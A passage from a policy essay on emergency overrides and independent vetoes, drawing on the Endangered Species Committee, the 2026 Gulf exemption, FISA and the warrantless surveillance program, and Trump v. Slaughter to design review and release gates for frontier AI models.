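The gate itself is a consultation. Biologists at one of two federal wildlife agencies assess a project and write an opinion on whether it is likely to jeopardize a species. If it is, they look for a "reasonable and prudent alternative", a feasible way to achieve the project's purpose without that danger. An agency needs an override only if there is no such alternative or it can't accept the one on offer. The Congressional Research Service's *ESA “God Squad” Exemption for Gulf Oil and Gas Activities* (2026) describes what happens next:

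1. The agency, a permit applicant or the governor of an affected state applies in writing to the Interior or Commerce Secretary.
2. Within 20 days, the Secretary checks that the applicant considered alternatives in good faith, did the required biological studies and made no irreversible commitment of resources.
3. The Secretary holds a hearing and writes a report on the alternatives, the public interest and possible safeguards.
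4. The committee votes in an open meeting. An exemption needs at least five votes, which members must cast in person.

The committee can grant an exemption only if it finds four things: no reasonable and prudent alternative exists; the project is in the public interest and its benefits clearly outweigh those of any course that would conserve the species; the project matters to a whole region or the nation; and nobody has made a forbidden irreversible commitment. The last condition stops applicants from building most of a project and then using the money they have spent to argue for an exemption. The committee must also order measures to limit the harm. If the Secretary of State certifies that an exemption would break a treaty, the committee can't consider the exemption.

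The statute allows 140 days for the hearing and report and 30 for the vote, so the whole process can take about six months.

The members are the secretaries of Agriculture, the Army and the Interior, the chair of the Council of Economic Advisers, the heads of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, and at least one person for the affected states. The president appoints all of them, including the state members, but their departments' differing interests have sometimes split the vote.

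### Tellico, Grayrocks and the spotted owl

The committee decided its first two cases on January 23, 1979. It unanimously refused to exempt the Tellico Dam. Charles Schultze, the president's chief economist, pointed out that the dam was 95% complete and its benefits still wouldn't cover the cost of finishing it. The second dam, Grayrocks, threatened whooping crane habitat downstream in Nebraska. The committee let it go ahead under a settlement in which the builders limited their water use and paid $7.5 million into a fund for the cranes' habitat.

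Tellico's supporters then went back to Congress. Representative John Duncan of Tennessee added an exemption for the dam to a spending bill, and the House accepted it in under a minute without anyone reading the text aloud. The Senate rejected the exemption at first but later narrowly accepted it, and President Carter signed the bill in September. An override procedure can't prevent this kind of bypass, because Congress can always change a law that an earlier Congress passed. Biologists later found snail darters in other rivers, and the government took the fish off the endangered list in 2022.

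In September 1991 the Bureau of Land Management asked to exempt 44 timber sales in Oregon forests where the northern spotted owl lived. In May 1992 the committee exempted 13 of them by five votes to two, and five was the minimum required.

According to press reports, the White House had summoned at least three members and pressed them to vote for the exemption. Environmental groups took the matter to a federal appeals court, which ruled in 1993 that members may not privately discuss a pending case with outsiders, including the president and White House staff, because the committee has to decide on a public record. The court ordered a hearing into the contacts but left the exemption in place, and the Clinton administration soon withdrew the request. The ruling may protect the vote as much as the five-vote threshold does, since the threshold means little if one person can privately tell members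 how to vote.

The committee's three cases in 47 years are weak evidence that it is very hard to use. According to the Congressional Research Service, most projects never need an exemption, because the biologists find no jeopardy or suggest an acceptable alternative. The committee's idleness in 2025 is better evidence. President Trump declared an energy emergency that January and, according to the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), told the committee to meet every quarter as part of the declaration. It did not meet for 14 months. Under the normal route, somebody still had to apply, even during a declared emergency.

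### The Defense Secretary's clause

The same section of the act contains a much shorter route to an exemption. The committee "shall grant" one if the Secretary of Defense finds it necessary "for reasons of national security". The statute doesn't define those reasons or specify what a finding must contain. Nobody had used the clause before 2026. The director of the conservation group Healthy Gulf told Legal Newsline that it had stayed unused through much larger wars and after the attacks of September 11.

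On March 13, 2026, during the war with Iran, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth sent Interior Secretary Doug Burgum a finding that national security required an exemption for oil and gas in the Gulf of Mexico. Fuel supply was a real concern. Iran was trying to block shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, and American gasoline passed $4 a gallon on the day the Endangered Species Committee voted, according to PBS News' *Trump's Endangered Species Committee exempts oil and gas drilling in the Gulf* (2026). The Gulf of Mexico produces almost 15% of U.S. crude oil.

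The finding, however, concerned how lawsuits might affect that supply. In May 2025 the National Marine Fisheries Service concluded that Gulf oil and gas activity was likely to jeopardize Rice's whale, mainly because of ship strikes. Only about 51 of the whales remain, according to Bloomberg Law's *‘God Squad’ Species Case Filed in the Wrong Court, DOJ Argues* (2026). The service proposed an alternative that relied on technology to prevent collisions. Environmental groups sued because they thought the service's opinion underestimated the risks, while Louisiana and industry groups sued because they thought it exaggerated them.

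Hegseth argued that a judge might throw out the opinion, which would end the industry's legal protection for accidentally harming wildlife and halt production. *Endangered Species Committee Exempts Oil and Gas Activities in the Gulf* (2026), from Harvard's Environmental and Energy Law Program, notes that he acknowledged production was not being halted. He wanted to remove the threat "rather than waiting to see if it materializes". To show that litigation was already disrupting companies' planning, he cited one trade press article and one company's statement in a lawsuit.

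A normal application would probably have failed, because the first criterion requires that no reasonable alternative exist and the fisheries service had just proposed one. No one had applied, and the Harvard lawyers Andrew Mergen and Erika Kranz report in *An Endangered Species Act Exemption Reveals Distrust of Process, Congress, and Courts* (Notice & Comment, 2026) that the industry does not seem to have asked for the exemption.

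On March 31 the members read prepared statements and voted unanimously to grant it. They generally said that Hegseth's finding left them no discretion. Their order covers exploration, development and production across the federal Gulf program, and states that the normal criteria and the duty to order safeguards do not apply. It also requires companies to continue the protective measures already in the wildlife agencies' documents, but Harvard EELP finds it unclear how anyone could enforce those measures under the act.

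The biologists had carried out the core check, but Hegseth's finding alone then removed its power to stop the drilling. The committee remained in place but only confirmed the decision he had already made.

#### Eight months on which court

The Center for Biological Diversity sued on March 18 to stop the meeting. Judge Rudolph Contreras refused a temporary restraining order on March 27. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Center For Biological Diversity v. Burgum*, he thought his court in Washington probably lacked jurisdiction and that a plan to hold a meeting was not yet a final decision. By mid-May there were eight challenges, three in that court and five in federal appeals courts, Bloomberg Law reported.

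On June 24 a judge in Maryland dismissed the environmental groups' older lawsuit against the 2025 opinion because the exemption had made it moot, as Farah reported in *Court dismisses lawsuit over Gulf oil and gas analysis* (2026). A finding based on the danger of litigation had ended some of that litigation before any judge could decide whether the danger was real. The exemption may also lead to new litigation. Holland & Knight (2026), a law firm, expects possible disputes over which activities are "associated with" the federal program and so exempt.

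On November 23 Contreras dismissed the suit by Healthy Gulf and four other groups, after similar dismissals on November 16 and 20. He ruled that Congress had required challenges to the committee's decisions to be heard in the appeals courts, according to *Judge Dismisses Gulf Wildlife Exemption Suit, Citing Appeals-Court Jurisdiction* (2026), an article on an animal advocacy site. He did not decide whether the exemption is lawful. That question is now before the Fifth Circuit, the appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, which has consolidated several challenges into one case.

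The Justice Department's *Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss Plaintiff’s Amended Complaint* (2026) made the jurisdiction argument that Contreras later accepted. NRDC (2026) replied that the trial court could hear the case because the committee exceeded its authority. On the substance, the government relies on the words "shall grant" and argues that the hearing, the report and the other steps apply only when someone submits an application.

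The challengers argue that the committee may act only after the wildlife agencies have found a conflict that no alternative can resolve. They also argue that the act allows exemptions only for a particular "agency action", not for a whole program of future drilling. The Center for Biological Diversity (2026) objects that the government treats the words "national security" as enough to waive the entire process. The challengers also dispute the finding itself. Earthjustice, in its complaint for Healthy Gulf, calls the threat from the courts "unrealized", and NRDC says that Gulf production is at a record high.

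The government's case looks stronger on the committee's duty, because the clause applies notwithstanding the rest of the act. It looks weaker on the finding, because judges can leave a flawed opinion in force while an agency corrects it, as the judge in the Louisiana case had done. But the courts may never examine the finding. Mergen and Kranz expect the government to argue that only the Secretary can judge national security necessity. If that argument succeeds, nobody will have reviewed the finding, since the committee thought it couldn't do so.

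### The president's air pollution exemptions

Under section 112(i)(4) of the Clean Air Act, the president may exempt a plant from limits on toxic air pollution for up to two years without a committee's approval. The president must determine that the technology to comply is not available and that the exemption is in the interest of national security. There is no hearing or vote, and Congress only receives a report. The president can renew an exemption any number of times.

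No president used this power before 2025. That March, the EPA set up an email address where companies could request exemptions. On April 8 Trump exempted nearly 70 coal-fired power plants from stricter limits the EPA had adopted in 2024. In July he added chemical plants, iron ore processors and facilities that sterilize medical equipment with ethylene oxide, a gas that causes cancer. In the fall he added copper smelting and coke production. By the end of 2025 the exemptions covered more than 150 plants.

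The coal proclamation said that the necessary controls did not exist in a commercially viable form and that plant closures would endanger the power supply. Later proclamations gave similar reasons, such as protecting the supply of chemicals and medical equipment. The claim about controls is doubtful for coal, because the EPA had found a year earlier that most plants already met the new limit on particles. The exemptions only postpone new limits, and older ones remain in force.

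The two overrides cover different rules, so the numbers aren't directly comparable. Still, the president exempted more plants in nine months than the committee had exempted projects in 47 years. Long disuse is also poor evidence that an override is hard to use, since both the air pollution power and the Defense Secretary's clause had been unused for decades before one administration used them widely.

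### The easiest route

An override is only as hard to use as its easiest route. Suppose an official approves 90% of strong requests and 20% of weak ones. If *a* is the chance that one member approves and seven members decide independently, the chance of getting at least five votes is

*21a⁵(1 − a)² + 7a⁶(1 − a) + a⁷*

The table applies this formula to those invented approval rates.

| Who can grant the override | Weak requests approved | Strong requests approved |
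|---|---|---|
| One official | 20% | 90% |
| Five of seven members who decide independently | 0.5% | 97% |
| Five of seven members who all follow the president | 20% | 90% |
| Five of seven independent members, or one official alone | 20% | Over 99% |

An independent committee does better than one official on both kinds of request, but almost all of its protection against weak requests disappears if the law also lets one official act alone. The third row shows the same loss without such a clause, because seven people who take instructions from one person are no better than one official. The 1993 ruling on private contacts therefore matters a great deal.

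The Pentagon's review of autonomous weapons has a similar weakness. Under the 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve certain weapons before development, and a similar group must approve them again before use. The deputy secretary of defense can waive this review, though not the separate legal review, for urgent military need, which is most likely to arise in wartime.

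### A committee for AI releases

An AI law could copy the species committee but leave out the clause that lets the Defense Secretary's finding force an exemption. The Secretary could still apply for an override, get a hearing within hours and present classified evidence, but the members would weigh the finding only as evidence. The law would also have to state that no other finding can replace the five votes. It would have to close other federal routes to releasing the model, as the FRONTIER Act does for restrictions, because officials would otherwise look for another statute to use.

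Three of the seven seats should go to people whom the president cannot dismiss at will. The president's own appointees could then supply at most four votes, so an override would need at least one vote from the other three members. How much independence the Constitution allows such members is disputed. An easier protection is to require that any contact with a member about a pending request be recorded within a day. A complete ban on contact, like the one from 1993, would be hard to follow in a war, when the same people constantly need to discuss other matters.

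The application would cover one model and one use, unlike the Gulf exemption. It would include the results of the five-day test, because the committee must decide whether a bad result should stop the release. The species committee's criteria transfer fairly well. Members would have to find that no model that has already passed could do the work, that the benefits clearly outweigh the danger, and that the developer has not yet done anything irreversible, such as publishing the weights. They would also have to set conditions, including a list of users and an end date. The law should name the court that hears challenges, so that a case doesn't spend eight months in the wrong one, and give that court a deadline.

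#### What it would cost in a real emergency

The species committee's six-month timetable would be too slow for the hospitals. An AI committee could meet by secure video within 24 hours of the reviewer's report, and each member could have a deputy, named in advance, who may vote in their place. Without deputies, if an attack left only five members reachable, all five would have to agree, and the approval rate for strong requests in the example would fall from 97% to 59%.

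Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on how many requests are weak. Suppose one in ten is weak, and approving a weak request causes an average loss of 100,000. The expected loss from bad approvals is then 2,000 per request with a single official (10% × 20% × 100,000) and about 50 with an independent committee. If each day of waiting adds a loss of 1,000, as in the severe case used earlier, a committee that takes two days loses about as much through delay as it saves by avoiding bad approvals.

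Members may also be more cautious than a single official, because each would share the blame for a disaster, while few people would blame them for a refusal. If that lowered each member's approval rate for strong requests from 90% to 70%, the committee would turn down about 35% of those requests. Some of those refusals would lead to deaths, and people who expected a refusal would be tempted to bypass the committee, as Tellico's supporters did.

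If the intruders are switching off ventilators this afternoon, even one day is too long to wait. One official could then use the break-glass procedure to open hosted access for named hospitals. Because this route also requires only one official, it needs a firm limit. Access would end after 72 hours unless five committee members voted to continue it.

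## Officials and courts with an independent veto

A *veto holder* is a person or body that can stop a release by refusing it and that supporters of the release cannot easily overrule or dismiss. Many officials appear to meet this definition but do not. For example, if a committee of seven needs five votes to approve the emergency release of the hospital model, any three members can block it. But if the president can replace those three by the next morning, they can only delay the release by a day.

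### What makes a veto real

A veto is real only if the release cannot lawfully go ahead without the holder's consent, the holder learns of the planned release in time to refuse, and the holder does not lose the job for refusing.

Most reviewers cannot block a decision they oppose. The FDA's outside advisers opposed the Alzheimer's drug Aduhelm, and the agency approved it anyway. Auditors check whether a company follows its rules, and testers such as CAISI measure what a model can do, but both can only report what they find. A critical report may embarrass an official who wants the release, but in an emergency many officials will accept that.

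A leader can quickly dismiss an official who refuses an order. In October 1973, two Justice Department leaders refused to fire the Watergate prosecutor, but President Nixon had him fired that same evening because the next in line agreed to do it. Public outcry soon forced Nixon to accept a new prosecutor. A veto holder without job protection can therefore still make a release more politically damaging, provided the public hears about the dismissal.

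### The surveillance court and the secret program

On paper, the special court that approves wiretaps under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) had a veto. Congress made FISA and the ordinary criminal wiretap law the only legal routes for such surveillance, and made it a crime to bypass them. Besides the emergency procedure described earlier, the act allowed 15 days of surveillance without a court order after Congress declared war. The judges had life tenure, so no president could dismiss them.

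The *Unclassified Report on the President's Surveillance Program* (Offices of the Inspectors General, 2009) describes how the government bypassed this court. Inspectors from five agencies interviewed about 200 people, though several central figures declined or did not respond. The government kept the full version classified until April 2015, when it released parts of it after The New York Times sued (Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General, 2019).

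After the attacks of September 11, 2001, CIA director George Tenet asked NSA director Michael Hayden whether his agency could do more. Hayden said it could not under its existing powers, then listed what would be useful and feasible with new ones. On October 4, President Bush authorized a surveillance program. In the part Bush later acknowledged, the NSA intercepted communications into and out of the country without a court order when there was a reasonable basis to think one party belonged to al-Qaeda or an affiliate.

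Congress had authorized military force on September 18 but had not declared war. Even if the authorization had counted as a declaration, the 15 days would have run out on October 3, the day before Bush signed.

#### The legal theory

John Yoo, a deputy in the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, wrote the legal opinions supporting the surveillance. He argued that Congress could not constitutionally limit the president's power to conduct searches that protect national security. On this view, FISA was only a "safe harbor", a procedure that ensured a wiretap was legal but was not the only lawful way to conduct one. The surveillance still had to be reasonable under the Fourth Amendment, and Yoo thought the need to defend the country made it so.

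Presidents have some wartime powers that Congress can't remove, so the theory had some basis. But Yoo left out the 15-day clause, which is strong evidence that Congress meant the act to apply in wartime. He also left out the steel seizure case of 1952, a leading precedent on the limits of a president's wartime powers. In January 2009 Steven Bradbury, then a senior official in the same office, wrote that a related argument of Yoo's was "not supported by convincing reasoning".

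#### Who knew

Bush personally decided which officials outside the program's operations could learn of it. Until May 2003, only three people at the Justice Department outside the FBI knew about it: Yoo, Attorney General John Ashcroft and the department's chief intelligence lawyer. Ashcroft approved the first authorization on the day he heard about the program. Yoo's own supervisor, Jay Bybee, never got access to the program and learned only from later press reports that Yoo had worked on it.

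Starting in January 2002, officials told only the presiding judge of the surveillance court about the program, and they did not ask the court to approve it. They also briefed selected members of Congress and their staff 17 times before the press revealed the program in December 2005. Hayden told the inspectors that nobody at these briefings ever suggested stopping it. But Senator Jay Rockefeller had written to Vice President Cheney in 2003 that he could not evaluate the program without consulting staff or experts, which the program's secrecy prevented.

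The program did have internal checks. Bush renewed it about every 45 days, issuing more than 40 authorizations in all, each with a finding that the emergency continued. Intelligence analysts supported each renewal with a threat assessment that some staff called a "scary memo". If an early draft was not compelling, CIA lawyers could ask the analysts for more threat information. No CIA director refused to sign. The NSA's inspector general checked files on individual targets and found no intentional misuse, but the review covered only whether staff were following the president's order, not whether the order was lawful.

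#### The refusal in March 2004

After Yoo left, Patrick Philbin took over as the attorney general's adviser on the program. He persuaded the vice president's counsel to let Jack Goldsmith, the new head of the Office of Legal Counsel, learn of it. Philbin and Goldsmith noticed the missing 15-day clause and found that Yoo's opinions did not accurately describe some of what the NSA was doing. They thought the 2001 resolution on military force could justify only part of the program. James Comey, the deputy attorney general, agreed. Attorney General Ashcroft also agreed on March 4, 2004, hours before he entered the hospital with severe pancreatitis and left Comey in charge.

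The existing authorization expired on March 11. White House counsel Alberto Gonzales asked for a 30-day extension, and Goldsmith refused to recommend one. Cheney warned Comey that he would be risking "thousands" of lives. On the evening of March 10, Gonzales and the president's chief of staff took the renewal to Ashcroft's hospital room. According to Comey, Ashcroft repeated the legal objections and then pointed to Comey as the acting attorney general.

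Bush renewed the program the next morning with Gonzales's signature in place of the attorney general's. No law required the attorney general to sign, so Comey had no formal veto. Goldsmith advised him that the president's reading of the law bound the executive branch, and Comey did not order the FBI to stop cooperating.

But Comey and Goldsmith drafted resignation letters. At 1:30 a.m. on March 12, FBI director Robert Mueller drafted a letter withdrawing the bureau from the program until someone clarified its legality. He would resign if Bush ordered the FBI to continue without further advice from the attorney general. Comey and Mueller each spoke with Bush later that morning. On March 17 Bush agreed to stop the activities that the department considered unlawful and to change others.

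#### Return to the court and Congress

The surveillance court began authorizing parts of the program, and the last presidential authorization expired on February 1, 2007. Congress passed a temporary law that August and a longer-lasting one in July 2008. The 2008 law let the government intercept, inside the United States, the communications of foreigners reasonably believed to be abroad. The Offices of the Inspectors General note that this power was broader than the part of the program Bush had acknowledged. The court now reviews general procedures each year instead of approving each foreign target.

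#### What held and what failed

The FISA court's veto failed for more than five years. The law required an independent judge to approve each wiretap in advance, and the judges were safe from dismissal, but the officials in charge of the program wiretapped its targets without asking them. Officials complained that FISA applications took too long and needed too much paperwork. Congress could have fixed this, as it later did, if the administration had asked openly.

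The Justice Department's refusal led Bush to change the program, but it only partly restored the law. Warrantless interception continued on a new legal theory, and one activity that Bush stopped, the bulk collection of data about internet messages, resumed that July under a court order. Bush never explained exactly why he gave way. The threatened resignations would have left a wartime president without his FBI director and much of his Justice Department in an election year, and could have exposed the program. The program also needed the cooperation of the NSA and the private companies helping it, and Gonzales told the inspectors that the attorney general's approval mattered to both.

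This kind of leverage is too uncertain for a release gate to depend on. It worked only after two and a half years, once a few stubborn lawyers had gained access to the program. Comey and his colleagues might also have been wrong about the danger. The Justice Department's inspector general later concluded that the program generally played a limited role in the FBI's counterterrorism work, which is some evidence that they were right, but Hayden considered the program a success.

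An AI gate could fail as the court did if officials copied an unreviewed model onto a classified network and told nobody outside it. A law could make this harder by forbidding the developer to hand over the model without the reviewer's signed consent, even if a senior official asks. But the penalty would have to be credible. In 2008 Congress protected the phone companies that had helped with the program from lawsuits, so a developer might expect similar protection.

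### Job protection after *Trump v. Slaughter*

Congress used to protect some officials by letting the president dismiss them only for a good reason. The Supreme Court removed much of that option on June 29, 2026, when it decided *Trump v. Slaughter* by six votes to three. Rebecca Slaughter had sued after President Trump fired her and another Democratic member of the Federal Trade Commission in March 2025. He had not claimed "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance", the only grounds the law allowed.

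Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the commission exercises executive power when it makes binding rules, decides cases and sues companies. He reasoned that the president must be able to dismiss those who use this power because the Constitution gives it to the president. The Court overruled whatever remained of *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 decision that had allowed independent commissions. The three dissenters thought the majority was ignoring a long practice that Congress and the public had relied on.

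The ruling directly covers only the trade commission, but dozens of agencies have similar protections. Those protections now appear precarious, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections*. The Court left open what happens to specialized courts such as the Tax Court, and to offices with no executive power. The same day, it voted five to four against letting Trump remove Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor, while her case continued. The majority placed the Federal Reserve among the bodies that do not exercise executive power, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). The National Constitution Center's *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* describes the Cook ruling as narrow and stresses that the administration had not let her argue her case.

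An office that only tests AI models and reports to Congress may have no executive power, so Congress can perhaps protect its head from dismissal. An office that can forbid a release almost certainly has executive power, and the president could then dismiss its head at will. It is therefore doubtful that Congress could protect the seats proposed earlier for an AI override committee. Filling them with judges might not help. Roberts wrote that when early chief justices served on government boards, the president could still have removed them from the boards, though not from the bench.

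The veto is safer with a federal court that settles a dispute between parties, as courts normally do. The law could have the government apply for an early release and let the reviewer oppose it. Judges don't know how to test a model, but they could check whether the reviewer ran the required tests and whether the model met the passing scores. Nobody has tried this, and someone would probably challenge it as work that doesn't belong to courts.

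Congress should also plan for the Supreme Court striking down the agency head's job protection. The Court usually leaves the rest of an agency's law in force when it does this, so the gate would remain, but its head would be easy to fire. The law could require a judge's approval for every emergency release if that happens.

### Cutting the reviewer's staff

A government can weaken a reviewer by cutting its staff, without dismissing its head or changing its duties. The Pentagon's office of operational testing, which Congress created in 1983, oversees realistic trials of major weapons and reports the results to Congress before full production. It can't block a weapon, but its reports have often embarrassed the Pentagon and manufacturers. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered its staff cut from 94 to 46, saying some of its work was redundant and not required by law. The Pentagon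 expected to save more than $300 million a year.

Hegseth may have been right that some of the work was duplicated, since the military services run their own tests. But the office kept its legal duties with half the staff to carry them out. A similar cut at an office that reviews AI models would soon cause a backlog. If the law releases models automatically at a deadline, that backlog would end the veto in practice.

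### Proposals for AI reviewers

The main American bill on frontier models, the FRONTIER Act in the House of Representatives, relies on private reviewers who have no veto. It would require a "very large" developer to hire an independent verification organization licensed by the Commerce Department. A developer is very large if it has had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development over three years. The verifier would see unredacted records and report at least every six months on whether the developer controls catastrophic risks adequately.

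A verifier that concludes a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk must refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary then decides whether to issue an emergency order, and the model can stay in use in the meantime. For less urgent problems, the developer has 14 days to describe how it has responded or plans to respond. The verifier then judges whether that is enough, but the bill sets no clear penalty for a developer whose response falls short. Bullock criticized this gap in the earlier draft, and it seems to remain in the July text.

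The developer also chooses and pays the verifier. Bullock warns that under a similar arrangement in Illinois, auditors will compete to cause their customers the least trouble, though he thinks federal licensing could prevent this. Fathom, which campaigns for independent verification, likes the competition because it lets verifiers improve their methods. The government would have to revoke a verifier's license if models it had verified proved inadequately safe, unless the verifier had identified the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. That gives verifiers a good incentive to report problems, but the bill sets no minimum term for a verifier. Unless the regulations add one, a developer could apparently replace a strict verifier with a milder one.

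A less noticed provision would let state attorneys general sign up to receive verifiers' reports, including urgent ones due within seven days of a troubling discovery. Most state attorneys general are elected, and none answers to the president. They could not block a release, but their access to the reports would make it much harder for a handful of people in Washington to keep a danger secret.

#### A review agency

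Rasser proposes a government agency instead. It would review models for 30 days before release, using outside evaluators and issuing written findings. For acute threats, it could run a 72-hour emergency review and then impose temporary restrictions, but it would have to issue a full written decision within 30 days. Rasser argues that the emergency review could be this fast because it would test one specific claim, such as a reported jailbreak, against results the agency already has.

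His remedies range from requiring a patch to switching a model off, so officials have less reason to choose between doing nothing and doing too much. To keep the agency independent, he recommends fixed, staggered terms for its leaders, protected funding, conflict-of-interest rules, and court review.

Rasser published this on July 23, more than three weeks after *Slaughter*, without discussing the ruling. Fixed terms alone probably won't protect leaders who can issue binding orders from dismissal. His plan also puts the burden of proof on the government and lets orders lapse if the agency misses its deadlines. That is fair to developers, but a president who wanted a restricted model back in use could dismiss the agency's leaders and wait for the order to lapse.

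Other proposals differ on whether a reviewer should have a veto. OpenAI's blueprint does not let the evaluator block a release. Eight days later, Anthropic proposed a regime modeled on aviation safety in which the government could block or reverse deployments that fail testing, as Khan notes. An earlier U.S. Senate bill, S. 5616, would have set up an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office to oversee frontier models.

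#### Reviewers in more than one country

A US president cannot dismiss a foreign official who holds a veto. The campaign group ControlAI wants Britain to turn its AI Security Institute into a regulator with power to enforce safety standards. The institute would still belong to a British ministry, so ministers could put pressure on it, and it could block a model only in Britain. The United States is very unlikely to let a foreign agency veto a release during a war. Sharing test results with allies is more realistic and would at least let someone outside the US government know about a bad result.

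Rasser wants allies to recognize each other's security evaluations, which would save companies from repeating tests. But if one country's approval counts everywhere, the other countries lose their chance to refuse. Allies could instead accept each other's evaluation data and still decide for themselves whether to approve.

#### Shared keys

The surveillance court could not stop the NSA because the NSA could start listening without the court's cooperation. A technical lock could change that for an AI model. The developer would encrypt the copy meant for emergency use and divide the key among several holders, such as the developer, the reviewer and a court.

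In 1979, Adi Shamir published a method for splitting a key among several holders. In the simplest version, the key is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis of a graph, and each of three holders gets a different point on the line. Any two holders can combine their points to work out the line and find the key. One holder alone learns nothing about the key, because a line through a single point could cross the axis at any height. More complicated curves allow other combinations, such as any three of five holders.

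The number of holders required for a release matters in an emergency, when some may be unreachable. If each of five holders is reachable 90% of the time, independently of the others, all five are available only 59% of the time, but at least three are available 99% of the time. Requiring three also ensures that at least three people know about a release before it happens.

An encryption lock on a model would not bind a developer that kept an unencrypted copy on its own servers, which it would need for ordinary use. The lock works better for a copy sent to a military or hospital network, and only if the hardware prevents people from copying the model once it's unlocked. No frontier developer is publicly known to use such a system for releases.

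### If the veto holder is wrong

A protected reviewer can also make a terrible mistake. Suppose the reviewer refuses to release the hospital model, patients die, and it later turns out the model was safe. Voters can punish a president for that but not a judge. Roberts similarly argued in *Slaughter* that dividing power also divides accountability.

The usual remedy is a fast appeal to a second body. FISA provided for appeals to a special review court from the start. In May 2002 the surveillance court limited how closely intelligence officers and prosecutors could work together. The government appealed, and the review court, meeting for the first time, ruled in the government's favor that November. This lawful route was open while the secret program was running. Six months would be too slow for the hospitals, but a panel of three judges, with deputies named in advance, could rule within a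 day.

Appeals also let some weak requests through. In the table, which uses invented figures, the reviewer approves 90% of strong requests and 5% of weak ones, and the government appeals every refusal. A panel that decides afresh reverses 80% of the refusals of strong requests and 10% of the refusals of weak ones. A panel that can correct only clear errors reverses 50% and 2%, respectively.

| Appeal | Strong requests released | Weak requests released |
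|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 5% |
| The panel decides afresh | 98% | 14.5% |
| The panel corrects only clear errors | 95% | 6.9% |

If judges decide each appeal afresh, they approve most of the strong requests that the reviewer refused, but the share of weak requests that get through almost triples. Having judges correct only clear errors looks like the better rule when a bad release could do far more harm than a refusal. The reviewer would have to give written reasons for each refusal within hours, so that the judges have specific reasons to check. The officials who want the release should have no say in which judges hear the appeal.

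## Laws that forbid waiver

Protecting the people who can refuse a release does little good if someone else can lawfully decide that no review is needed. Suppose a judge will approve the hospital model only after it passes a five-day test, but a cabinet secretary may waive the test. If the secretary does so, the judge can no longer block the release. A *statutory bar on waiver*, a law under which nobody may waive a requirement even in an emergency, prevents this. Few gates have one, and most rest on rules that are easier to undo.

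| Legal form | Who can set it aside | What that takes | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal policy | The department's head or a delegate | A signed memo | Pentagon Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons |
| Regulation | The agency that wrote it | Usually months of public procedure, but days in an emergency | FDA rules on patients' consent |
| Statute with a waiver | The official the statute names | A finding that meets the statute's conditions | The consent law for troops, 10 U.S.C. 1107 |
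| Statute without a waiver | Congress | A new law | S. 2938, if Congress passes it |
| Constitution or treaty | Supermajorities, or a government that withdraws | Often years | The ban on torture |

The torture ban, in the last row, is less secure than it looks. The United States joined the Convention against Torture on the understanding that its courts would not enforce the main articles directly, so the ban's domestic force comes mostly from ordinary statutes. A country can also leave the convention on a year's notice. The ranking covers only lawful ways out of a rule, but officials can also reinterpret a rule or break it. The torture ban fared worse after 2001 than the vaccine law two rows above it.

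### Changing a regulation in days

A US federal agency that wants to change a regulation normally publishes a proposal, invites comments, answers the important ones and waits at least 30 days before the new rule takes effect. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, it can skip these steps for "good cause", meaning that they would be impracticable, unnecessary or contrary to the public interest, but it has to state its reasons in the rule. Rules about military or foreign affairs functions are exempt from the procedure.

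Judges can reject a weak claim of good cause, but they defer somewhat to agencies in a real emergency. In 2022 the Supreme Court let the health department require COVID-19 vaccination at many hospitals and nursing homes without a comment period, because the department explained that it wanted the rule in force before the winter flu season.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, found that agencies published about 35% of major rules from 2003 to 2010 without proposing them first, mostly under the good-cause exception. Many of those rules were routine. In April 2025 President Trump told agencies to use the exception to repeal regulations they consider unlawful. If an AI gate exists only as a regulation, an agency could therefore repeal it within days of an attack, and a court might need months to restore it.

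### The Barrier Removal Board

An internal policy is even easier to set aside. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed the AI strategy of the Department of War (2026), the administration's name for the Defense Department. The strategy creates a "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly and can waive any requirement that does not come from a statute. It lists "test and evaluation and certification" among the possible "blockers", along with contracting, data sharing and the security approvals that software needs before it can run on a military network.

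The board's power doesn't depend on a declared emergency. Even in peacetime, staff are to weigh risks "as if we were at war". The under secretary for research and engineering sets up the board and can refer a blocker that the board can't remove to more senior officials.

Hegseth's main reason is that military AI is a race. In the memo, he accepts that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He wants the newest commercial models in military use within 30 days of their public release, because troops using months-old models lose an advantage. He also expects the department to learn more from field trials that give feedback within days than from long reviews beforehand. In a speech three days after the memo, Hegseth said the department now treats barriers to AI development as "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences", according to Lopez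 in *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*.

The memo reasonably asks offices to accept one another's security approvals, which saves time without dropping the check because another office has already done it. If testing is waived, however, nobody does it. Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* advises contractors to expect shorter timelines for both security approvals and testing.

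*Governance as a "Blocker"*, a 2026 article from George Washington University's law school, argues that the memo wrongly treats oversight and speed as a direct trade-off. It says safeguards that were once standard become exceptions officials can negotiate away. The article is most persuasive on staffing. Deciding well which tests to skip takes experienced people, and the department has been losing procurement staff to retirements, buyouts and layoffs. The article says the gap between the power to waive and the capacity to oversee is a risk to the integrity of procurement.

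There is no public list of the board's waivers, so outsiders can't tell whether it has dropped vital tests or mostly duplicate paperwork. A GAO review of another office supports the worry about staffing. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports the review's finding that the office the Pentagon chose in 2022 to oversee its responsible use of AI had filled only three of ten posts by February 2026.

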